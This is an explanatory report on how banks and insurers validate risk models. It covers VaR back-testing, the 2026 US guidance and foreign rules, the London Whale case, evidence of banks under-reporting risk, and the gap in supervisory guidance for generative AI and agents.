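Back-testing is outcomes analysis on a period that the developers did not use. For models whose outcomes take years to arrive, the 2011 guidance told banks to add early warning measures that start soon after launch, but supervisors still want a full back-test eventually. For instance, a bank that models five-year losses can check after three months whether missed payments exceed the forecast.

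The best-known back-test covers value-at-risk (VaR), a forecast of how much a bank could lose on its trading positions. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99 percent level is $10 million, the bank should lose more than $10 million on only 1 percent of trading days. Each loss above $10 million is a breach, or "exception". The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced its version of the test in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Banks count their breaches every quarter over the latest 12 months, or about 250 trading days.

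A sound model should have an average of 2.5 breaches in 250 days, but the number will vary by luck. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k breaches is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from 250. The committee sorts the results into a green zone of up to four breaches, a yellow zone of five to nine, and a red zone of ten or more. The committee's current text, *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, calls the middle zone amber and gives the probabilities from which the table below is calculated.

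| True share of days with a breach | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model therefore leaves the green zone in about 11 percent of years, and a model with three times as many breaches as it should have stays there in about 13 percent. Changing the limit would reduce one error but increase the other. If supervisors rejected models only at seven or more breaches, they would reject a sound model 1.4 percent of the time but accept the 3 percent model 37.5 percent of the time.

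More data helps, but slowly. If each year is independent, the 3 percent model has less than a 2 percent chance of staying in the green zone for two years running. But over five years, a sound model has about a 43 percent chance of leaving the green zone at least once.

The difference between 1 and 3 percent affects how much capital a bank must hold. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a bank must set its VaR at 2.33 standard deviations to cover 99 percent of days, but only 1.88 to cover 97 percent. The sound model's VaR is nearly a quarter higher, so the bank has a financial reason to prefer the bad model.

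The Basel Committee handles the uncertainty by raising the penalty as the evidence against a model grows. Under its current rule, the multiplier for a bank's capital requirement is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 at five breaches to 1.92 at nine, and is 2.00 in the red zone. Under the 1996 framework, a bank in the yellow zone had to show that its model was sound to avoid an increase. In the red zone, supervisors presumed that the model had a problem and normally raised the multiplier automatically.

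The bank also has to explain each breach. The cause may be an error in the system, such as a missing overseas office, a model that is too crude for some instruments, an unexpected market move, or a trade made after the bank calculated its forecast. The causes matter because ten unrelated breaches are harder to excuse than ten in one market crisis, which may have a single cause. A count of breaches also doesn't measure their size, so a bank that loses slightly more than its forecast on three days gets the same green result as one that loses ten times its forecast on three days.

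Banks have to run the test twice, once with actual profits and losses and once with the result they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. The higher number of breaches counts. Otherwise, fee income could hide trading losses that the model failed to predict.

Few other financial models can be tested this clearly, because few make daily forecasts that can be checked the next day. Even with 250 checks a year, the test can reliably detect only models that are badly wrong.

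### Inventories, limits and the power to reject

Validators can't examine a model they don't know about, so banks keep an inventory. Under the 2011 guidance, it should cover all models across the firm that are in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry should give the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs, the people responsible for it and the dates of its validations. The inputs matter because they often come from other models, and an error in one model can spread to all the models that use its output. The PRA adds that a retired model may be useful as a challenger.

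Large banks have too many models to examine them all closely, so they rank them. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance bases a model's materiality on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it covers. A model that sets capital for a $40 billion mortgage book deserves much more attention than one that forecasts calls to a help desk. The bank may only need to record an immaterial model, monitor it, and watch for changes that would make it material. The PRA also considers complexity and expects validators to reassess each model's rank independently. Otherwise, an owner could avoid a thorough review by describing the model as unimportant.

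Validators can recommend limits on a model instead of simply passing or failing it. If they find a weakness in a lending model, they might recommend that the bank use it only for loans below a certain size, or only alongside a second model. The 2011 guidance also let banks adjust outputs in a cautious direction, but warned that this doesn't always make the outputs safe. For example, choosing a very bad outcome from a model's range of forecasts is not cautious if the range itself is wrong.

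Under the 2026 guidance, a bank that needs a model before validators have finished should tell users about the model's limitations and consider extra controls, such as closer monitoring. In 2011, supervisors wanted such exceptions to have time limits, which keep them from becoming a permanent way around validation.

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to reject a model if its faults were too serious to fix within its framework. The possibility of rejection affects every earlier stage, because developers have much less reason to answer a validator's questions if the bank will use the model anyway.

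### What the April 2026 guidance changed

The US agencies kept most of the method when they revised their guidance in 2026. Effective challenge still requires expertise, independence and the standing to get a model changed, and validation has the same three elements. The main changes are in how much detail the agencies give and what happens to a bank that departs from the guidance. The table draws on the old and new guidance and on a law firm's comparison, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

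| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | No threshold at first; the FDIC set one of $1 billion in assets in 2017 | Mainly relevant above $30 billion |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Independence | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and culture | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Board of directors | Approves policies, with an annual review | No specific duties; clear roles and accountability |
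| Departing from the guidance | Formally non-binding, but linked to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for this alone |

A bank below the size threshold may still find the guidance relevant if it relies heavily on complex models. The change continued an existing trend, since the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual validation.

The promise not to criticise also has a limit, since supervisors can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. They can't object merely because a bank skipped a step in the guidance. An examiner who finds that nobody has reviewed an important model for four years must therefore explain why this endangers the bank.

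The agencies now put the quality of a review above the bank's organisational structure. This is partly a change of emphasis, because the 2011 guidance already described independence as a means to an end. The change is reasonable, since a separate validation department can do poor work. But the rigour of a review is harder to check than a reporting line on an organisation chart, because judging it takes someone who can repeat part of the review. Under the new approach, examiners need more skill and have fewer specific requirements to cite.

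Generative and agentic AI fall outside the 2026 guidance altogether.

### The UK, Canada and the euro area

Other supervisors have kept more of the detail. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles, SS1/23, took effect on 17 May 2024. They apply to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These firms must show that validators have separate reporting lines from developers and model owners. They must also make a senior manager responsible for model risk and assess themselves against the principles at least once a year.

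The PRA made a small change to SS1/23 on 23 April 2026, six days after the US agencies replaced their guidance. *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarified that a firm does not have to meet the principles before getting permission to use an internal model. A newly approved firm has 12 months to comply.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will extend *Guideline E-23* to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, on 1 May 2027. The 2017 version covered deposit-taking institutions. Firms asked for a narrower definition of a model during the consultation, but OSFI kept it "intentionally broad" and expects firms to match their controls to each model's risk. The US agencies instead excluded simpler tools from their definition.

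The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. These banks need its permission to calculate capital requirements with internal models, so the ECB can refuse a model that a bank's own validators have passed. The ECB (2025) published a revised guide to these models on 28 July 2025. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025) reports that the new section on machine learning requires models to be explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

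The ECB also set out more specific organisational options for keeping validators independent, according to *ECB guide to internal models*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions. The firm's *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models* describes a further revision that kept the machine learning section and the main principles of governance.

### Insurers' capital models

Insurers' models are often harder to validate than banks' trading models because they forecast events for which there is too little data to test the forecasts. Under Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5 percent of possible outcomes over the next year, a threshold often described as a 1-in-200-year loss. An insurer can calculate the amount with a standard formula or, with its supervisor's approval, an internal model.

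Counting breaches is almost useless here. Suppose one insurer's model is correct, while another's is so optimistic that its "1-in-200-year" loss occurs once in 50 years. Over 20 years, the correct model has a 90 percent chance of no breach, and the bad model has a 67 percent chance. A supervisor would have to wait 148 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one breach of the bad model. Over that time, the correct model would have a slightly better than even chance of a breach too.

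Data can't directly confirm an insurer's estimate of a 1-in-200-year loss, so Solvency II requires several indirect tests. In one, insurers must compare their model's results and main assumptions with experience at least once a year. This can show that ordinary claims vary more from year to year than the model assumes. If the model gets ordinary years wrong, there is little reason to trust it about extreme ones. But a model can describe ordinary years well and still underestimate disasters.

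Another test is profit and loss attribution. At the end of the year, the insurer divides its result among causes such as storms, share prices and changes in life expectancy, then checks whether its model covers those causes. If the model's risks don't explain a large part of the result, the model has probably left out a risk. The insurer can learn this without waiting for a disaster.

Validators also test the calculation itself. A capital model may simulate 100,000 versions of the next year, and its 1-in-200-year loss depends on the worst 500. Validators rerun the model with the same inputs but different random numbers to check that this figure barely changes. A stable figure shows that the simulation is large enough, but doesn't show whether its assumptions are true.

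In a reverse stress test, the insurer starts from its own failure and works back to the events most likely to cause it. Managers can then judge whether the model assigns those events a sensible probability. For example, a severe earthquake followed by the collapse of a major reinsurer might ruin the company. If the model treats the two events as unrelated, validators can question that assumption even if the combination has never occurred.

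The rules also require validators to be independent of the people who develop and operate the model. Under the "use test", an insurer must show that it relies on the model in its own decisions. An insurer that used one model to set its capital and another to run its business would have a reason to make the capital model look good.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) also compares insurers' internal models by running studies in which insurers apply them to the same artificial investment portfolios. Differences in the results therefore come from the models, not from the insurers' investments. Supervisors can then question insurers whose estimates are unusually low, but the comparison will not reveal a mistake that all the models share.

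### Reserves for claims that take decades

An insurer must also estimate how much it will pay on policies it has already sold. Some claims take decades to emerge. Workers exposed to asbestos, for example, may fall ill 30 or 40 years later. To deal with this, actuaries usually apply several methods to the same claims, so they routinely compare models.

Suppose an insurer collected $100 million in premiums last year and expected claims to cost 70 percent of that, or $70 million. Customers have reported $20 million of claims so far. In previous years, 25 percent of the final cost had been reported by this stage.

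- The expected claims method ignores the reports and keeps the original estimate of $70 million.
- The chain ladder method projects the reports forward using the past pattern, which gives $20 million ÷ 0.25 = $80 million.
- The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method takes the $20 million already reported and adds the original estimate for the 75 percent still to come. The result is $20 million + 0.75 × $70 million = $72.5 million.

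Chain ladder reacts strongly to a few early claims, while the expected claims method misses a bad year entirely. Actuaries look at why the two methods' results differ and usually give more weight to reported claims as a year matures.

Likely outcomes can fall outside the $10 million range between the lowest and highest results. If a backlog in the claims department means that only 20 percent of the final cost has been recorded, not 25 percent, chain ladder should give $100 million and Bornhuetter–Ferguson $76 million. Both original figures were too low because both methods used the same outdated reporting pattern. Actuaries guard against such shared errors by using information from outside the calculation, for example by asking claims staff about backlogs or repeating the estimate with payments instead of reported claims.

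They also test the estimate before the last claim arrives. If another 20 percent of the cost normally emerges in the second year, the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method predicts 0.20 × $70 million = $14 million of new claims. If $22 million arrives instead, the insurer knows within a year that something is wrong. The early warning measures that US supervisors recommended for banks use the same idea. This test works less well for a hazard like asbestos, which may produce hardly any claims in the early years.

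### Comparing catastrophe models

Many insurers buy hurricane and earthquake models from specialist companies. A hurricane model simulates many thousands of years of storms. It estimates the wind at each insured building, the damage the wind would do, and the amount the insurer would pay under its policies. Different vendors' models can produce very different estimates for the same buildings.

Suppose one vendor puts an insurer's 1-in-200-year hurricane loss at $400 million and another puts it at $700 million. The insurer would do better to compare the models stage by stage than to use the $550 million average, because if one model has a serious fault, the average includes part of the error. It might find that both models give similar storm frequencies and wind speeds, but that one predicts much more damage to older roofs. It can then check the damage predictions against its own claims from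 past storms and adjust the model that fits them worse.

Insurers validate forecasts of very rare events mainly by testing the parts of the model that produce them, because they can't observe enough 1-in-200-year losses. They can compare the model with records of how many hurricanes have reached each stretch of coast, weather station measurements of the winds in past storms, and claims files showing how much damage a given wind did. Some steps still require judgement, such as estimating the frequency of storms stronger than any on record. Agreement between vendors is weak evidence on these points, because they all rely on much the same history of storms.

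Vendors keep parts of their models secret, which limits what insurers can check. In 1995, Florida set up a state commission to review hurricane models against published standards. Its specialists visit the vendors and examine confidential material that customers don't normally see. This gives insurers an alternative to trusting the vendor or testing the model only from the outside.

### Insurers' use of AI

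Supervisors are now applying similar requirements to AI in insurance. In August 2025, EIOPA published an opinion for national supervisors on AI governance and risk management. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The high-risk class includes systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. EIOPA wants insurers to consider fairness, data quality, record-keeping, explainability, human oversight and accuracy, with stricter controls where a system could do more harm.

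US states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. In December 2023, the association adopted a model bulletin on AI that each state can choose to issue. The bulletin calls for insurers to have a written programme for governing their AI systems, including those bought from suppliers. The programme should cover validation and testing, and the bulletin warns insurers that regulators may ask for the documents. In 2025, the association began developing standard questions to help examiners assess how insurers use AI.

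In Canada, OSFI's *Backgrounder* states that guideline E-23 covers AI and machine learning as well as traditional actuarial models. According to Insurance Business' *OSFI imposes strict AI oversight rules on Canadian insurance industry*, insurers will have to set performance thresholds and have a backup plan in case a model fails. They must review each model on a regular schedule, and also when they first deploy it, when they update it, and when its data change significantly or its performance deteriorates. Systems that keep learning in use need special procedures because they may have changed since the validators examined them.

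## Does this system catch bad models?

The system catches some bad models, but nobody outside the banks can say what share. The failures that have become public suggest that a bank's own checks are weakest when a model's error saves the bank money. Researchers and supervisors have found such errors by comparing many banks' models, after each bank had accepted its own.

### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies fail to repay their debts. The loss arose in its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Bruno Iksil, who built the portfolio, became known as the London Whale because his trades were big enough to move prices. A task force at the bank reported on the loss in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its own report,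 *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March.

The office had a limit of $95 million on its value-at-risk (VaR), the daily loss that it should rarely exceed. In January 2012 it went over the limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. Staff had been developing a new VaR model because they believed the old one overstated the risk. They began using it at the end of January, and the reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the positions hadn't become safer. The office was back within its limit and went on buying. Over the first quarter, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the net amount of debt that the contracts covered.

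An independent group inside the bank had reviewed the model before approving it. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried under pressure from the office. They did only limited back-testing, after the model's developer told them the office lacked the data for more. They also decided they didn't need to compare the new model's results with the old one's, because the new model was more sophisticated and so should be more accurate.

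The new model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the relative change is 9.5 percent. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8 percent. The formula therefore made the market look half as volatile as it was. This error may not explain the whole fall in VaR, since the new model also differed from the old one in design. A reviewer could have found the error by recalculating one row by hand.

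On 10 May 2012, the bank disclosed a $2 billion loss on the portfolio and went back to the old model. It also corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blamed "sloppy implementation" and calculation mistakes, according to IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*. The business magazine CFO reported that some of the office's risk managers had not felt independent enough to challenge its practices. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders were building the position.

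The bank skipped the shadow run. It should have calculated VaR with both models on the same positions every day, worked out why the results differed, and checked both against the next day's profit or loss. This would have been one of the easiest comparisons in finance, because a trading desk, unlike a lender, doesn't have to wait long for outcomes or work with missing ones.

The test need not have taken long, either. If daily results follow a normal distribution, losses should exceed a VaR set at half its proper level on about 12 percent of days, instead of the intended 1 percent. Reviewers who investigated whenever they saw two or more breaches in 40 trading days would catch the halved VaR 96 percent of the time and raise a false alarm about a sound model 6 percent of the time. But they would have to test the spreadsheets the office was going to use, because a back-test of the developer's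 prototype can't reveal a mistake someone later makes in copying it.

A correct model might not have prevented the loss. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly responded by raising the limits or ignoring them. The traders also valued their positions favourably, which hid part of the losses. The bank later cut its first-quarter profit by $459 million because it no longer trusted those valuations. A back-test using the traders' figures would have compared the model's predictions with outcomes they had altered.

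JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) acknowledged that the office's judgement, execution and escalation of problems had been poor, and that scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio's complexity. The bank's *Form 8-K* (2013) announced that directors would get more systematic reports on model risk and model approvals. Yet by April 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth model for this portfolio since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

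One case can't show how common such failures are. The bank had independent reviewers, written standards and an old model to compare with the new one, and all three failed when the office needed a lower number.

### Different banks, same loan

Larger samples are needed to tell whether banks' models are generally biased in the same direction. Many large banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default, and supervisors use the estimates to set how much capital the bank must hold. For a two-and-a-half-year loan to a large company, on which the bank expects to lose 45 percent if the borrower defaults, the Basel formula requires about $9.19 of capital per $100 lent when the estimated probability of default within a year is 2 percent. The requirement falls to $8.45 at 1.5 percent and $7.39 at 1 percent. A bank that reports 1 percent when the true probability is 2 percent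 therefore cuts its capital requirement by about a fifth.

Syndicated loans can help reveal such understatement. In a syndicate, several banks lend to one company under the same contract, so they should report about the same probability of default. If one bank reports 1 percent and the others report 2 percent, differences between borrowers can't explain the gap. A single gap is weak evidence, but a bank that reports lower probabilities than its partners on most of its shared loans probably has a biased model.

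Matthew Plosser and João Santos used this design on US syndicates. The 2014 version of their paper, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, found that banks differed by up to one percentage point in the probability of default across a whole portfolio, and that banks with less capital reported lower risk. In the published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, the pattern held after they allowed for each bank's usual level of optimism, so it isn't simply that some banks are always optimistic and also happen to have little capital. The effect was larger for big, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to dispute.

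Plosser and Santos found that weak banks' estimates did less to explain the interest rates on loans than the estimates of banks with more capital did. This is evidence against the idea that weak banks gave low estimates because they knew something good about the borrower, since better information should help to explain the rate the borrower paid.

Banks can also disagree for legitimate reasons. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared the default probabilities that nine large US banks assigned to the same syndicated loans. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. Most of the disagreement was scatter, with a bank above its peers on one loan and below them on the next. Scatter largely cancels out across a portfolio, so it affects a bank's capital much less than consistently high or low estimates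 would.

Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, traced banks' disagreements over the same loan to credit models, incentives and private information. Loans that banks disagreed about more carried higher interest rates, even after the researchers controlled for loan and borrower risk. Lenders seem to charge for the uncertainty, so forcing every bank to report the same number would discard information.

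Comparing banks with one another can't reveal an error that all of them share. For that, researchers need actual defaults.

### Checking the estimates against defaults

Germany introduced capital requirements based on banks' own models in 2007, and banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. For some years, the capital requirement depended on the bank's own risk estimate for some loans but not for others. *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual loans to test whether banks' estimates changed once capital depended on them. It concluded that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain.

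In an earlier version of the work, Behn and colleagues reported that borrowers' default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks' regulatory estimates implied. Under the capital formula above, an error of that size lowers the capital requirement by 8 to 20 percent for a borrower with a true default risk of 2 percent.

A gap between forecast and outcome doesn't prove bias by itself. A probability of default for capital purposes is meant to be a long-run average, so even an unbiased model should have underestimated defaults in the years after 2007, which included a severe recession. But the recession affected both groups of loans, and a related German study, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such error in the banks' estimates for loans under the traditional approach. The recession therefore can't easily explain an error that appears only where it lowers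 the bank's capital requirement.

According to an early version of *The limits of model-based regulation*, loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans, yet carried lower capital requirements and higher interest rates. The higher interest rates suggest that the banks' lending staff recognised the extra risk and charged for it, while the estimates sent to the supervisor left it out. The "use test" for insurers is meant to limit the danger of such a mismatch.

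### Under-reporting on the trading desk

Banks have the same incentive to understate trading risk. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks understate VaR when they are short of capital, using a sample of banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013.

A bank can breach its VaR too often because its model is poor or because it has chosen to report too little risk. The number of breaches alone can't distinguish these. The researchers therefore looked at timing, using a design that Begley and colleagues set out in a presentation:

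breaches next quarter = effect of equity this quarter + model quality + chance

In their 2014 draft, Begley and colleagues found that a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity led to three times as many breaches in the following quarter. Equity here is the logarithm of the bank's own capital as a share of its assets. The published abstract calls the increase in breaches substantial but gives no multiple. If breaches came only from poor modelling, there would be no obvious reason for them to increase after a bank's equity fell.

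Equity also tends to fall when markets are turbulent, and models fail more often then even at banks that report honestly. To test whether turbulence or saving capital explained the pattern, the researchers used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly. A market shock should affect banks on either side of that point similarly, but a bank trying to save capital has reason to act differently on each side. The results supported the capital-saving explanation. Under-reporting was also more frequent when risk across the financial system was high and supervisors most needed accurate figures.

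A bank can report a lower VaR without falsifying anything, because VaR depends on choices such as how to simulate price changes, how long to assume the bank will hold its positions, and how many years of past prices to use. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected these choices by hand from banks' documents. Reported risk differed systematically with the method, and banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods.

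### Why a bank's own checks can miss the bias

The banks in these studies reported the biased estimates to their supervisors, so the estimates had already passed whatever checks each bank applied. The researchers did not observe the validators, so they can't say whether the validators missed the bias, objected and were overruled, or went along with it. But even good validators would have had difficulty seeing the bias from within a single bank.

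Suppose a bank has 500 business borrowers and estimates that 1 percent will default this year, when the true rate is 1.5 percent. Its validators expect five defaults and decide to investigate if they see ten or more, which would happen about 3 percent of the time with a correct model. With this faulty model, it would happen in only about 22 percent of years. These figures assume that defaults are independent. In practice defaults cluster in recessions, so the validators have to tolerate a wider range. If 20 banks with the same error pooled their results, their 10,000 borrowers should produce about 150 defaults instead of the predicted 100, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance.

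Validators also review decisions one at a time. If three defensible choices each lower reported risk by 10 percent, together they lower it by 27 percent, but a validator who asks only whether each choice is acceptable will approve all of them. It would be more useful to ask which way each choice moves the result, and to be suspicious if all the choices favour the bank. Even then, one bank's validators can't tell whether weaker banks make such choices more often than stronger ones, because that requires comparing banks.

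Most of the evidence is old. The trading sample ends in 2013, only two years after the 2011 guidance, and the German data come from the first years of a new regime. The studies are strong evidence that incentives can bias models that banks have officially accepted, but much weaker evidence of how much bias remains now.

### Europe's yearly comparison

European supervisors now make the cross-bank comparison themselves. They look at risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's loans and other assets, each counted in proportion to its estimated risk, and which determine how much capital the bank needs. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed banking rules for the EU, once found that differences in balance sheets and regulation could not explain half of the variation in banks' risk-weighted assets, according to GlobalCapital's *Bank models create half of all RWA variation, says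 EBA*. The unexplained half might come from the banks' own methods.

EU law requires a benchmarking exercise every year. For market risk, banks value the same made-up portfolios and calculate their risk, much as insurers do in EIOPA's studies. For credit risk, banks report the estimates they use for real borrowers and loans. Supervisors can then check each bank's models and see how results vary across the industry. The EBA (2025) notes that banks also learn how their estimates compare with their peers'.

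The EBA (2026) published the latest results on 18 June 2026. In the test of internal market-risk models, which covered 43 banks in 13 countries, differences in VaR remained historically low. Banks differed more in two other measures, VaR calculated for a period of market stress and the risk of sudden defaults or downgrades. Supervisors judged most of the deviations justified.

The exercise also covers the standardised approach, in which the rules prescribe the calculation. Dispersion in the approach's main component still averaged 8 percent. Some banks converted foreign currencies differently or put shares in different industry categories. The EBA flagged seven banks for further review. Comparisons across banks can therefore catch mistakes in carrying out a calculation, such as a wrong formula in a spreadsheet, as well as disagreements about how to model risk.

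When a bank's estimates differ significantly from those of its peers, its supervisor has to find out why. If the bank's model understates risk and real differences in its business don't explain the gap, the supervisor must require a correction. By law, corrections must not impose a preferred method or encourage herding. Without that restriction, banks could avoid trouble by moving their estimates towards the average, and the comparison would stop providing independent information.

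Credit risk is harder to compare because banks lend to different people. The EBA (2026) reported that the spread of default probabilities narrowed in several types of lending between 2015 and 2024. The spread of estimated losses when a borrower defaults showed no clear trend or narrowed only slightly. Differences in actual default rates and in collateral, such as the value of a mortgaged house, explained part of the variation in each.

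A narrower spread among banks' estimates is good news only if the estimates are also right. Default rates had been rising since 2022 for most kinds of consumer lending, and for some of these the average estimate rose more slowly. The EBA took this as a sign that the estimates might have become less cautious. Some lag is normal because banks are supposed to estimate a long-run average, but comparing banks with each other would not reveal a lag they all shared.

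The latest report also compares two estimates from the same bank. Banks forecast defaults for their published accounts as well as for capital, so each bank's estimates can be checked against each other. For company loans under the advanced approach, the accounting estimate was 81 percent of the capital estimate at the median bank. The accounting estimate should normally be lower, because capital rules add safety margins and minimum values, but in about a quarter of cases it was higher. There can be a good reason for this, since accounting forecasts respond faster to the economy, but a supervisor should ask for it. A bank that tells its shareholders to expect more defaults than it tells its supervisor resembles the German banks that charged higher interest on loans they had rated as safe.

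Banks' estimates of default probability also vary more in their accounts than in their capital calculations. For the same company loans, the standard deviation across banks was 40 percent of the average for capital purposes and 74 percent for accounting. The EBA gives several reasons, including that accounting estimates lack minimum values and safety margins and are more sensitive to the economy. So at least some of the agreement among capital models probably comes from the rules that constrain them.

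Supervisors have meanwhile reduced their dependence on banks' models. By June 2025, internal credit models covered less than half of performing exposures at EU banks, though the share was 57.6 percent at the largest institutions. Once the floor in the latest Basel rules is fully in force, a bank's models can't bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas give. The standard formulas are crude, but they serve as a challenger whose result can override the champion's. For the 2026 market-risk exercise, the EBA planned to collect only standardised results, even from banks with internal models.

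### When the supervisor runs its own models

In its yearly stress test, the Federal Reserve relies more on its own models than on comparing banks with one another. It collects detailed data on large banks' loans and trading positions, then uses its models to estimate what would happen to each bank in a hypothetical severe recession. The projected fall in a bank's capital helps set the extra capital it must hold. This requirement doesn't fall if the bank's own model is more optimistic.

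This solves the incentive problem, because the Federal Reserve doesn't earn more when the estimated losses are low. But its models can still be wrong, and they may fit some banks poorly. If a supervisor uses one model for every bank, the model's errors affect all of them at once.

Banks have long complained that they can't check or challenge models they can't see. In December 2024, the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other business groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that the law required it to let the public comment on its stress-test models and scenarios. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish the models in detail and invite comments before making major changes. Board member Michael Barr dissented. In February 2026, the board kept banks' existing stress-test requirements in place until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first.

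The objection to disclosing the supervisor's model is that banks would adapt to the test. Suppose the model assumes a 5 percent loss on every loan in some category, although the riskiest loans in it would lose 15 percent. A bank that knows this can fill its books with the riskiest loans, which pay the most interest, without needing more capital. The 5 percent average might have been right when the supervisor built the model, but it would be too low once banks learned of it and shifted to riskier loans.

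If a model is secret, outside experts also can't find its errors, and a bank with an unusual business can't explain why the model's estimates are wrong for it. Publishing the model but keeping the future scenario secret would help only a little, because banks could still look for assets whose losses the model underestimates in any recession.

Full disclosure has a poor precedent. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant US mortgage companies, published its stress-test model in 2001. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, blamed a house-price scenario that was too mild and the regulator's failure to update the model. Public rules may have slowed updates, but a regulator can still update a model it has published, so the case is at least as much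 evidence against neglecting a model as against disclosing it.

### How often do validators stop a model?

The best defence of validation is that its successes are private. When a validator finds a wrong formula before launch, the developer corrects it and nobody outside the bank hears about it, whereas a model that fails in use may lead to a loss, an inquiry and a fine. A list of public disasters is therefore weak evidence of how many bad models the system lets through.

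Banks rarely publish how many models their validators reject or restrict, so this defence is hard to test. The most useful public figures come from a supervisor, the ECB, which reviewed internal models at 65 large banks in 200 on-site investigations between 2016 and 2021. Its inspectors made more than 5,000 findings, and the resulting decisions raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, roughly 12 percent of the amount calculated with the models under investigation. The models were already in use, so the banks' validators had either missed the faults or failed to get them fixed. The findings ranged from minor to serious, and some reflected the ECB's wish for common standards, but the effect on capital was too large for the faults to have been mostly documentation problems.

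A rejection rate would be ambiguous even if banks published it. If validators reject 2 percent of models, they may be too lenient, or developers may have learned not to submit poor work. A high rate could mean strict validators or careless developers. Restrictions are even harder to count, because one bank may record a formal limit where another would treat the same restriction as advice.

A bank could measure its validators' performance more directly by having two teams review the same model separately. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults, which would make the total about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If both tend to overlook the same kinds of fault, their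 lists will overlap more and the bank will underestimate how many faults remain.

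## How are banks applying these practices to generative AI and agents?

Banks are applying model risk practices to generative AI unevenly, because US supervisors have left most of the choice to them. Some banks validate an AI assistant before employees can use it, while others classify the same product as office software and skip validation. Generative AI produces text, images or computer code. An AI agent also takes actions, such as sending a payment, through connected software.

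### The gap in the 2026 guidance

In a footnote to the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies called generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and put them outside its scope. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so it applies to a neural network that estimates an applicant's probability of default, but not to a language model that drafts the loan officer's report on the same applicant. The agencies still expect each bank to determine controls for generative and agentic tools through its own risk management.

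It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a language model that produces a number. In *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, the consultant and former regulator Shannon Kelly reads it as covering only generative and agentic systems that don't produce quantitative estimates. On that reading, a language model that outputs a default probability is still a model under the guidance. But the footnote doesn't include that condition, so a bank could also treat the system as exempt.

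Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, discussed the exclusion in a May speech (Federal Reserve, 2026). She said that supervisors had expanded the scope of the old guidance over time, and she asked which parts of model risk management should apply to AI. The agencies have promised to invite public comment on such questions through a formal request for information. In May, RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) criticized the agencies for giving no timeline. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the agencies still planned to issue the request, but they do not appear to have done so by early December.

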